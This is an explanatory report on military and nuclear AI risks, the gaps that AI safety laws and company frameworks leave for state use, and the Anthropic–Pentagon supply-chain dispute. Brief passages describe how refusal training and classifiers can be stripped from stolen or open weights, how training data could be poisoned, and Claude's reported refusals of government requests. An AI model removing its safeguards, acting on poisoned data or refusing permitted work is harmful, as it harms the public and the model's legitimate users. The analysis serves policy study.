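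The fourth route is fabricated information. AI makes it easier to produce convincing fake recordings and documents, which could make it harder for governments and the public to agree on what happened or to coordinate a way out of a crisis. A third party might exploit the confusion to make two rivals fight each other, which is called *catalytic* escalation. A fake video could anger the public and make it harder for a leader to back down. It probably wouldn't trigger a launch by itself, since nuclear states have their own satellites and radars.

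The fifth route is a cyberattack on nuclear command and control. AI helps an intruder find a way in, and the victim then has to guess whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its weapons. If the victim assumes the worst, it may use its weapons while it still can. An attack meant only for conventional forces could have the same effect, because some communications and weapons serve both conventional and nuclear forces. When Maas and colleagues wrote in 2023, there was no evidence that states were systematically using AI in cyberattacks. The GTG-1002 campaign and recent tests of AI agents have made AI-assisted intrusion more plausible, but there is no public evidence that an AI agent has broken into a nuclear command system.

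Finally, AI could contribute to a catastrophe by upsetting the balance between rival states. It could help one state find the weapons that another relies on for retaliation, or make the other state believe that those weapons can be found. Competition could also lead governments to deploy AI before they have made it safe.

Maas and colleagues don't estimate how likely each route is, and such estimates would be very uncertain because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. A promise of human control mainly addresses the first route. In the other five, a person can still give the order to launch but be misled, rushed or frightened into it.

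### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

States protect their ability to retaliate by hiding some of their weapons, usually on submarines or on launchers that move by road. An attacker has to find, track and destroy each one before it can fire. AI could help by picking out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea, steering cheap naval drones that follow it, or searching satellite images for launchers.

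Let *d* be the chance that an attacker finds and destroys any one launcher in time. If the defender has *n* launchers and each survives or fails independently, the chance that the attacker destroys all of them is

P = dⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 1 launcher | 4 launchers | 50 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 61% |

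Large forces are safe until tracking becomes almost perfect and then lose their protection quickly, while small forces are exposed much sooner. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one submarine on patrol, so its position can be closer to the first column than the last. The assumption of independence may also understate the risk. A new technique that could find one submarine of a certain type could probably find the others, so the whole fleet might become visible at once.

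A simple calculation shows how this could start a war without any automated launch. Suppose a government would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival struck first, a loss of *F* if it struck first itself, and no loss if neither attacked. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is about to strike. Waiting has an expected loss of 100*q*, so striking first looks better when

q > F / 100

If the rival's submarines are safe, the rival can retaliate with great force and *F* might be 95. The government would then have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If AI allowed it to destroy most of the rival's weapons first, *F* might fall to 40, and being just over 40% sure would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and real leaders also have moral reasons not to kill millions of people. The rival can make the same calculation, and will itself become more afraid when it realises that the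 government is more willing to strike.

The state whose submarines are exposed might also escalate first, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned. It might put its missiles on higher alert, let junior officers launch them if headquarters is destroyed, or fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Each step would make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely. A drone sent only to watch a submarine could provoke these steps, because the state that sent it can't easily prove that it isn't preparing an attack.

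Submarines and mobile launchers might remain hard to track for a long time. The oceans are very large, and software can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up. On land, analysts have few good images of mobile launchers for training a model, and some of the specialists cited by Maas and colleagues expect this shortage to last. Defenders can also use decoys and quieter submarines, perhaps designed with AI. An attacker would need to be confident of finding almost everything, since one surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. This makes a deliberate disarming strike unlikely in the near future, but a government in a crisis may still fear one, because it may not know how well its rival's tracking works.

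### Could AI improve warning?

AI might also make nuclear war less likely by helping governments recognise false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a mistake, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Software that compared the satellite signal with radar, weather and other data might have detected the error regardless of who was on duty.

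The benefit could be large, but alarms would still usually be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system that never misses an attack also gives a false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Any given alarm would then have about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to only about 9%. Officers might trust each alarm more, although it would still probably be false. They would also find it harder to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did, if the system hadn't made a mistake in living memory.

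AI might also save time. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. If software shortened the analysis of an attack warning by three minutes, a leader could use that time to think or to telephone the other side. But the military might use it to prepare a faster launch instead, and a rival with faster missiles could cancel the gain.

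Better surveillance can also calm a crisis by showing that the other side's bombers are still on the ground and its missile crews aren't preparing to fire. But the same images would help a government target its rival's launchers.

A cautious government could use AI to challenge alarms but never to raise one or recommend a launch. The AI's worst error would then be to dismiss a real attack. How bad that would be depends mostly on whether the country's weapons could survive the attack. A government with well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether the missiles are real and still retaliate, while one that expects to lose its submarines has to decide before the missiles arrive.

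## What AI laws and company frameworks count and leave out

The main AI safety laws and company policies cover private developers and the customers who might misuse the developers' models. They mostly leave out armies and governments, which run most of the drones, targeting systems and nuclear warning systems described so far.

Two American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text is available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. New York's equivalent is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

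The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI product and adds duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, as the people who led its drafting explain on an EU AI Act website.

AI companies also write their own frameworks, which state the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards to a model. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, according to Raman and colleagues.

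The table uses the 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and the version of Anthropic's policy from early 2026.

| Document | Harm covered | Severity threshold | Actor assumed | Use by states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by an unsupervised model; loss of control | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Anyone | Excludes lawful activity of the federal government |
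| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Anyone | Same exclusion; government bodies don't count as developers |
| EU AI Act and code | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | No figure | Anyone, especially malicious actors | Excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | No figure for known weapons; far worse than COVID-19 for new ones | People with basic technical training; teams with expert support | No threshold for lawful military use |
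| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Novices; experts | No threshold for lawful military use |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Severe" harm, without a figure | Actors with low to medium resources | No threshold for lawful military use |

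### How large is a catastrophe?

These thresholds are far apart. NotPetya, the self-spreading program of 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the usual estimate. If an unsupervised frontier model had done the same damage, the loss would have been about ten times SB 53's threshold, assuming courts counted all of it as property damage, but still far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

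The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. A similar attack with a model's expert help would pass the American states' threshold if at least 38 of the survivors had serious injuries. It would probably not reach OpenAI's threshold, because most of the 5,800 injured were not gravely hurt. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed or infected 22 people, too few for either threshold. COVID-19 has killed at least seven million people, about 140,000 times the 50 in the state laws.

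New York originally set its threshold at 100 people. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law adopted California's definition instead. Two large states now use the same threshold, which is convenient for companies, though the number 50 doesn't seem special.

The state laws set a low threshold, but they aren't stricter than the company frameworks, because the two have different consequences. When a model crosses a company's threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and summarise their risk assessments, but it never forbids a release. The developer chooses the capability thresholds in its framework and can change them later if it publishes the revised framework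 and its reasons within 30 days.

Both state laws therefore mainly make companies' own promises enforceable. This helps, because a company could previously ignore its framework without breaking any law written to prevent this. But the penalties are small. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company subject to the fines.

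The EU Act has no casualty figure. In AGORA's copy, the Act defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities" and by harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other firms build on the model. Under the code, a company estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. Georgetown University's CSET lists four risks that every company must assess: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This approach is more flexible than a casualty figure and can cover slow harms that never amount to one incident, but it leaves more room for a company and a regulator to disagree about what is acceptable.

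### SB 53 and the federal government

SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the RAISE Act uses the same words. The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53, and a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists it among the bill's amendments.

The exclusion covers only lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not apply to California's police or a foreign army. A company would find it hard to judge whether a classified operation was lawful. If a Californian company's model gave a foreign weapons laboratory expert help with nerve gas, the risk would count, because the definition covers CBRN assistance to anyone.

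Most military uses would fall outside SB 53 even without the exclusion. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the software that steers a small drone takes far less to train. When a large model recommends targets, a person usually approves them. The law counts killings only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a developer could argue that even a hurried approval is oversight. The harm must also come from a single incident, while mistaken targeting usually kills people over many strikes.

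New York's RAISE Act would also place no developer duties on an army that trained its own frontier model. The duties apply to a "person", and the act's definition of that term lists individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups.

The same conditions exclude some private attacks. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did most of the work while people made a few important decisions. If a similar campaign did $2 billion of damage, it might fall outside the definition because the attackers supervised the model. Legislators presumably wanted to separate what a model does by itself from ordinary crime committed with a software tool. But it seems odd to treat an attack as less of an AI risk because of that supervision, and victims would have little reason to care about the difference.

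Specialised biological design tools also fall outside the law unless they are broad and large enough to count as frontier models. California's legislators wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need another law.

The incident-reporting rules are weak on stolen models, which matters more for weaponisation by states. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the company might have nothing to report under this rule until somebody was hurt, and by then the service could have been using the model for years. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators deliberately limited some types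 of incident to those that cause actual harm. That limit makes sense for minor malfunctions but works badly for theft, because early reports are the most likely to help.

### The European exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is broader than the American exclusion. It exempts AI systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever the type of organisation, so a private arms manufacturer gets the same exemption as an army. A separate clause exempts systems from outside the EU if people in the EU use only their output, and only for these purposes. Article 2(3) also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

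EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change any of this. They rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and international law already governs defence. The first reason is a good one, since the EU can't regulate what its members never gave it power over. The second is weaker because it assumes that international law has suitable rules for military AI, and governments have not yet agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

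The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Tech Policy Press) that the Act applies to a military system as soon as someone uses it for civilian purposes, even briefly. A drone that an army lends to a fire service would need to meet civilian rules that its makers had no reason to follow when they designed it. If they trained its software on classified data, they may not be able to show a regulator how they trained it.

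National security can also be hard to separate from public security, as a writer on Verfassungsblog, a German website about constitutional law, points out. An intelligence agency that uses face recognition to find a foreign spy is exempt from the Act, while police who use it to find a robber are not. A terrorist plot could plausibly fall under either heading, and a government that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to choose national security.

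Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used for military purposes but doesn't mention AI models. A model is the trained software, and a system is a product built with it. The paragraphs of Article 2 on research refer to both, so the omission may well be deliberate. If so, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is one of its customers, while the ministry's targeting system is exempt.

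This would still give regulators little influence over how an army uses the model. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. A company might have to show that its model doesn't give terrorists too much help with a virus, but not that an army's software can distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier. A ministry that trained a model in secret for its own use would probably have no duties, because the Act exempts research before a product reaches the market and leaves national security to the member states.

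### Novices, experts and state programmes

Company thresholds describe what a model can do and also whom it could help, because uplift depends on what an attacker already has.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for "non-novel" weapons and CB-2 for "novel" ones. Under the wording from early 2026, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to create or obtain and deploy weapons whose potential damage goes far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic updated the CB-2 threshold in August.

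The 2025 version of the higher threshold applied to a model that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. The 2026 version no longer mentions states, though an expert-backed team could work for one, and it drops radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which may exclude some kinds of help that the old version covered. For example, a model that helped a government make a well-known nerve agent twice as quickly might have met the 2025 threshold but would be hard to fit into the 2026 one.

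OpenAI's framework also sets its first threshold by the help a model gives novices. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, create a *known* threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help.

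Under Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for CBRN weapons, the company's staff have to estimate how much additional harm actors with low to medium resources could be expected to cause in a set of reference scenarios. This is closer to measuring risk than a list of skills is, but outsiders can't easily check the estimate without knowing the scenarios and the assumptions behind them.

All three companies concentrate on people with limited resources. One reason is that these people are likely to gain the most from an explanation, and they far outnumber governments. Another is that most of them need an account, so the company can do something about them. Neither reason rules out a large gain for states, which already have the laboratories that beginners lack.

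Companies do treat states as possible thieves in their policies, but they promise only limited protection against them. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 for its more dangerous models was meant to stop most criminals and hackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for a government that lawfully buys access to a model and uses it to find people to kill.

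The same is broadly true of the most prominent scientific assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with backing from more than 30 countries, covers emerging risks from general-purpose AI. Its chapters on malicious use deal with crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It has no chapter on military use, and software built only to guide a weapon falls outside its scope because it isn't general-purpose AI. The report doesn't compare military AI with other risks, so the lack of a chapter isn't evidence that experts consider military AI a minor danger.

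### Why safeguards bind customers more than governments

Companies use several layers of protection against misuse. They train the model to *refuse* dangerous requests. They also run *classifiers*, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. As part of *account checks*, a company may ask for proof of identity before it unlocks sensitive functions, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close accounts.

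If training stops nine in ten dangerous requests and a classifier stops nine in ten of the rest, one request in 100 gets through. Someone who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Account checks can therefore add a lot of protection even if they are no more accurate than the classifier at identifying dangerous requests. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, and a trick that works against both layers would succeed much more often. An attacker might also open new accounts, which proof of identity makes harder.

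All of this depends on the company running the model and wanting to stop the user. With an ordinary customer, both are normally true.

A government that buys access can negotiate different terms, and it may run the model on a classified network where the company's staff can't read the conversations. Anthropic has allowed some government customers to use Claude in ways that its standard rules forbid, and in 2025 it introduced versions for national security work that refuse less often when handling classified material. One sensible reason for this is that an analyst who studies enemy weapons has to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. But the company then relies mainly on the government to keep to the contract.

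A government can also avoid the company's account checks by training its own model, downloading an open one or stealing the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. Individuals can do this with open models, so the safeguards constrain them only while the best available models stay closed.

Governments also have legal power over companies. A ministry can threaten to cancel a company's contracts or change the law, and the company has no comparable power over the ministry. Safeguards therefore work worst against the company's own government. They work best against a foreign state that is trying to stay hidden. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude through ordinary accounts, and Anthropic closed them.

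### "Mind the Gap"

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker criticised this whole approach in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. They argue that policymakers have focused on the hypothetical danger that AI models will help people make CBRN weapons, and have neglected what armies already do with AI.

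Their main concern is *ISTAR*, a military term for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which includes the work of systems such as Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza. A mistake in these uses can kill civilians now, without anyone first having to invent a weapon or master a laboratory technique.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also think the focus on CBRN weapons has produced the wrong rules. If the danger is that a very capable model will teach someone to make a virus, it makes sense to regulate models above some amount of training computation and to restrict the release of their weights. But neither measure does much about targeting, because an army can choose targets with smaller models and ordinary surveillance data. The criticism applies well to the 10²⁶ threshold in the two state laws, although both laws came after the paper.

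Khlaaf, West and Whittaker make a less familiar argument about proliferation. Developers train commercial models on huge collections of data that include personal information, and they have no reliable way to stop that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting. An enemy could exploit it too. Armies that build on commercial models inherit the models' weaknesses. Someone might plant misleading text on the web for a developer to collect as training data, and so influence a military system without breaking into a military network. The researchers conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

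They are right about what the rules leave out. Suppose a targeting system built on a commercial model wrongly recommended striking a full hospital, an officer approved the strike, and 200 people died, four times the figure that two American states use to define a catastrophe. Because of the officer's approval, SB 53 would probably not count the deaths, and it would expressly exclude them if the strike was a lawful federal operation. The EU Act would exempt the system, and the strike would cross no threshold in the company frameworks.

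Raman and colleagues cite Khlaaf's work when they warn that a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse could lead to neglect of current hazards. They therefore include discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption in their list of intolerable risks, but military use is not one of their eight categories. It seems easier to add civilian harms to a framework than harms a government causes on purpose.

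The best reply to *Mind the Gap* is that a hypothetical danger can deserve as much attention as one that kills people every month, if it could kill enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mistakes by AI targeting systems kill 1,000 people a year and that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million. The expected deaths are equal if AI adds a one in 10,000 chance of such a pandemic each year. Waiting until the danger is actual would also be too late to prevent it.

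The danger is also less hypothetical than it was in 2024, because Anthropic now treats its best models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Beginners' laboratory results, however, remain much less impressive than the models' test scores. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker could fairly answer that nobody knows whether the added chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. But nobody knows how many deaths AI targeting adds either, because armies made fatal targeting mistakes before they had AI.

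Defenders of the current rules can also argue that different institutions are responsible for different risks. A company can stop a stranger from getting help with nerve gas, and a state legislature can make that company publish its tests. Neither has much control over how a national army fights, which is a matter for defence ministries, military courts and treaties. Governments do sometimes restrict their own use of AI. In October 2024, as Raman and colleagues note, the Biden administration called on federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI. Such a policy is a weaker safeguard than a statute because a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

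The division of labour is a good reason for SB 53 not to regulate air strikes, but a poor one for leaving military use out of public risk assessments, or for exempting companies from telling anyone outside the government when their models contribute to a disaster. A legislature could require companies to report such cases confidentially without trying to direct the army. The argument from scale doesn't count against this requirement either, because states may be the actors best able to use a model's help to cause mass casualties.

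## Contracts and treaties that limit military use

Civilian AI laws exempt most military use, so the main outside limits on what an army does with AI are its suppliers' terms and the international law its government accepts. Suppliers can change their terms quickly, but those terms cover only their own products, whereas a treaty can cover every weapon a state owns, but only if the state agrees to it.

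### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

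That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. He defended the limit on mass surveillance because legislators had written the existing laws before AI changed what was possible. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law doesn't yet address the problem. For example, an agency might lawfully hold separate records of people's movements, purchases and contacts, which AI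 could combine into a detailed picture of almost everyone.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the government decides how to fight and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical technology. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

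On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

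Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

### The rulings of August and September

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief to the other court. She struck it down on 27 August. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems, and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

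Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but Hegseth had gone much further by banning military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

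The challenge to the second designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld this designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They also rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that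 the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

The appeals court majority was especially worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an important operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had refused some government requests. In one refusal, which the government's lawyers repeatedly cited in California, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. But the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and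 could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

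The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they concern different laws. The September majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California. But the majority's reasoning might apply to any company that disagreed with the Pentagon about terms, since every developer trains its own models and can update them. The best reply is probably that Anthropic had given the Pentagon a specific reason to expect refusals by announcing which uses it wanted to prevent.

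### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. Vincent's (2026) *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

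On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

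The designation remains in force. It stops contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work but doesn't cover the rest of the federal government. As of September, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute he described is much broader than the one in the California record, where Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction except its two limits.

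### Could a supplier enforce its terms?

Even before the dispute, Anthropic had no way to enforce its limits on military use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't read them, and the monitoring software couldn't block anything.

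The terms might still have had some effect, because officials may obey a contract even when nobody can check whether they do, and military lawyers would have had to consider it. But a government that dislikes the terms can turn to another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If five suitable suppliers each have an 80% chance of refusing a particular use, and they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will agree (1 − 0.8⁵). Unless one company's model is far better than the others, a limit that only it sets mostly affects who gets the contract.

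### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google both used to have broader restrictions than the two Anthropic defended. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when it removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and its newer principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights. In the summer of 2025, each company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, like Anthropic's.

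OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Under its published terms, the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but may not use it to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

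| Company | Earlier public position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specific military uses allowed, others prohibited | Kept only its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | No military or warfare use, until January 2024 | All lawful purposes, with limits on autonomous weapons tied to existing rules |
| Google | No AI for weapons, from 2018 to February 2025 | General principles without a specific ban on weapons |

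OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons sounds like Anthropic's but is weaker because it depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a weapon that meets it could select its own targets without breaking OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it would run the model on its own cloud systems and involve staff with security clearances. That could give it a better view of how the military uses the model than Anthropic had, which may matter more than the wording of the limit.

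Congress could make the "lawful" standard stricter for every supplier at once. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI. Neither has passed, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

### Humanitarian law and weapons review

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, already applies whether or not they use AI. Its rule of *distinction* requires armies to tell civilians from combatants and attack only military targets. The rule of *proportionality* forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of *precautions* requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as rechecking a target or choosing a different time to attack.

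Applying the principle of distinction might sometimes require only recognising objects, which software can do. Proportionality is harder to automate because the law doesn't specify how much military advantage justifies a given loss of civilian life. Destroying a bridge may be proportionate in the morning, when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but not in the afternoon, when only refugees are using it. A person who launches a weapon that may attack hours later has to judge proportionality without knowing what the circumstances will be at the time of the attack.

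A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires its members to review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36, they must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but reviews weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results.

Weapons reviews were easier when weapons didn't change after being reviewed. If an army retrains a drone's software every few weeks, last year's review may no longer describe how the drone behaves. Reviewing every update would be slow in a war, but the process would be almost useless if updates were never reviewed. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the review whenever an update changes which targets the weapon attacks or where it can operate. General-purpose models are also hard to review,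 because an army may buy a chatbot that isn't a weapon and later use it to recommend targets.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

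According to A News, the conference gave the experts a mandate to keep developing the instrument in 2027 and 2028, including how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend its legal form in 2028. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

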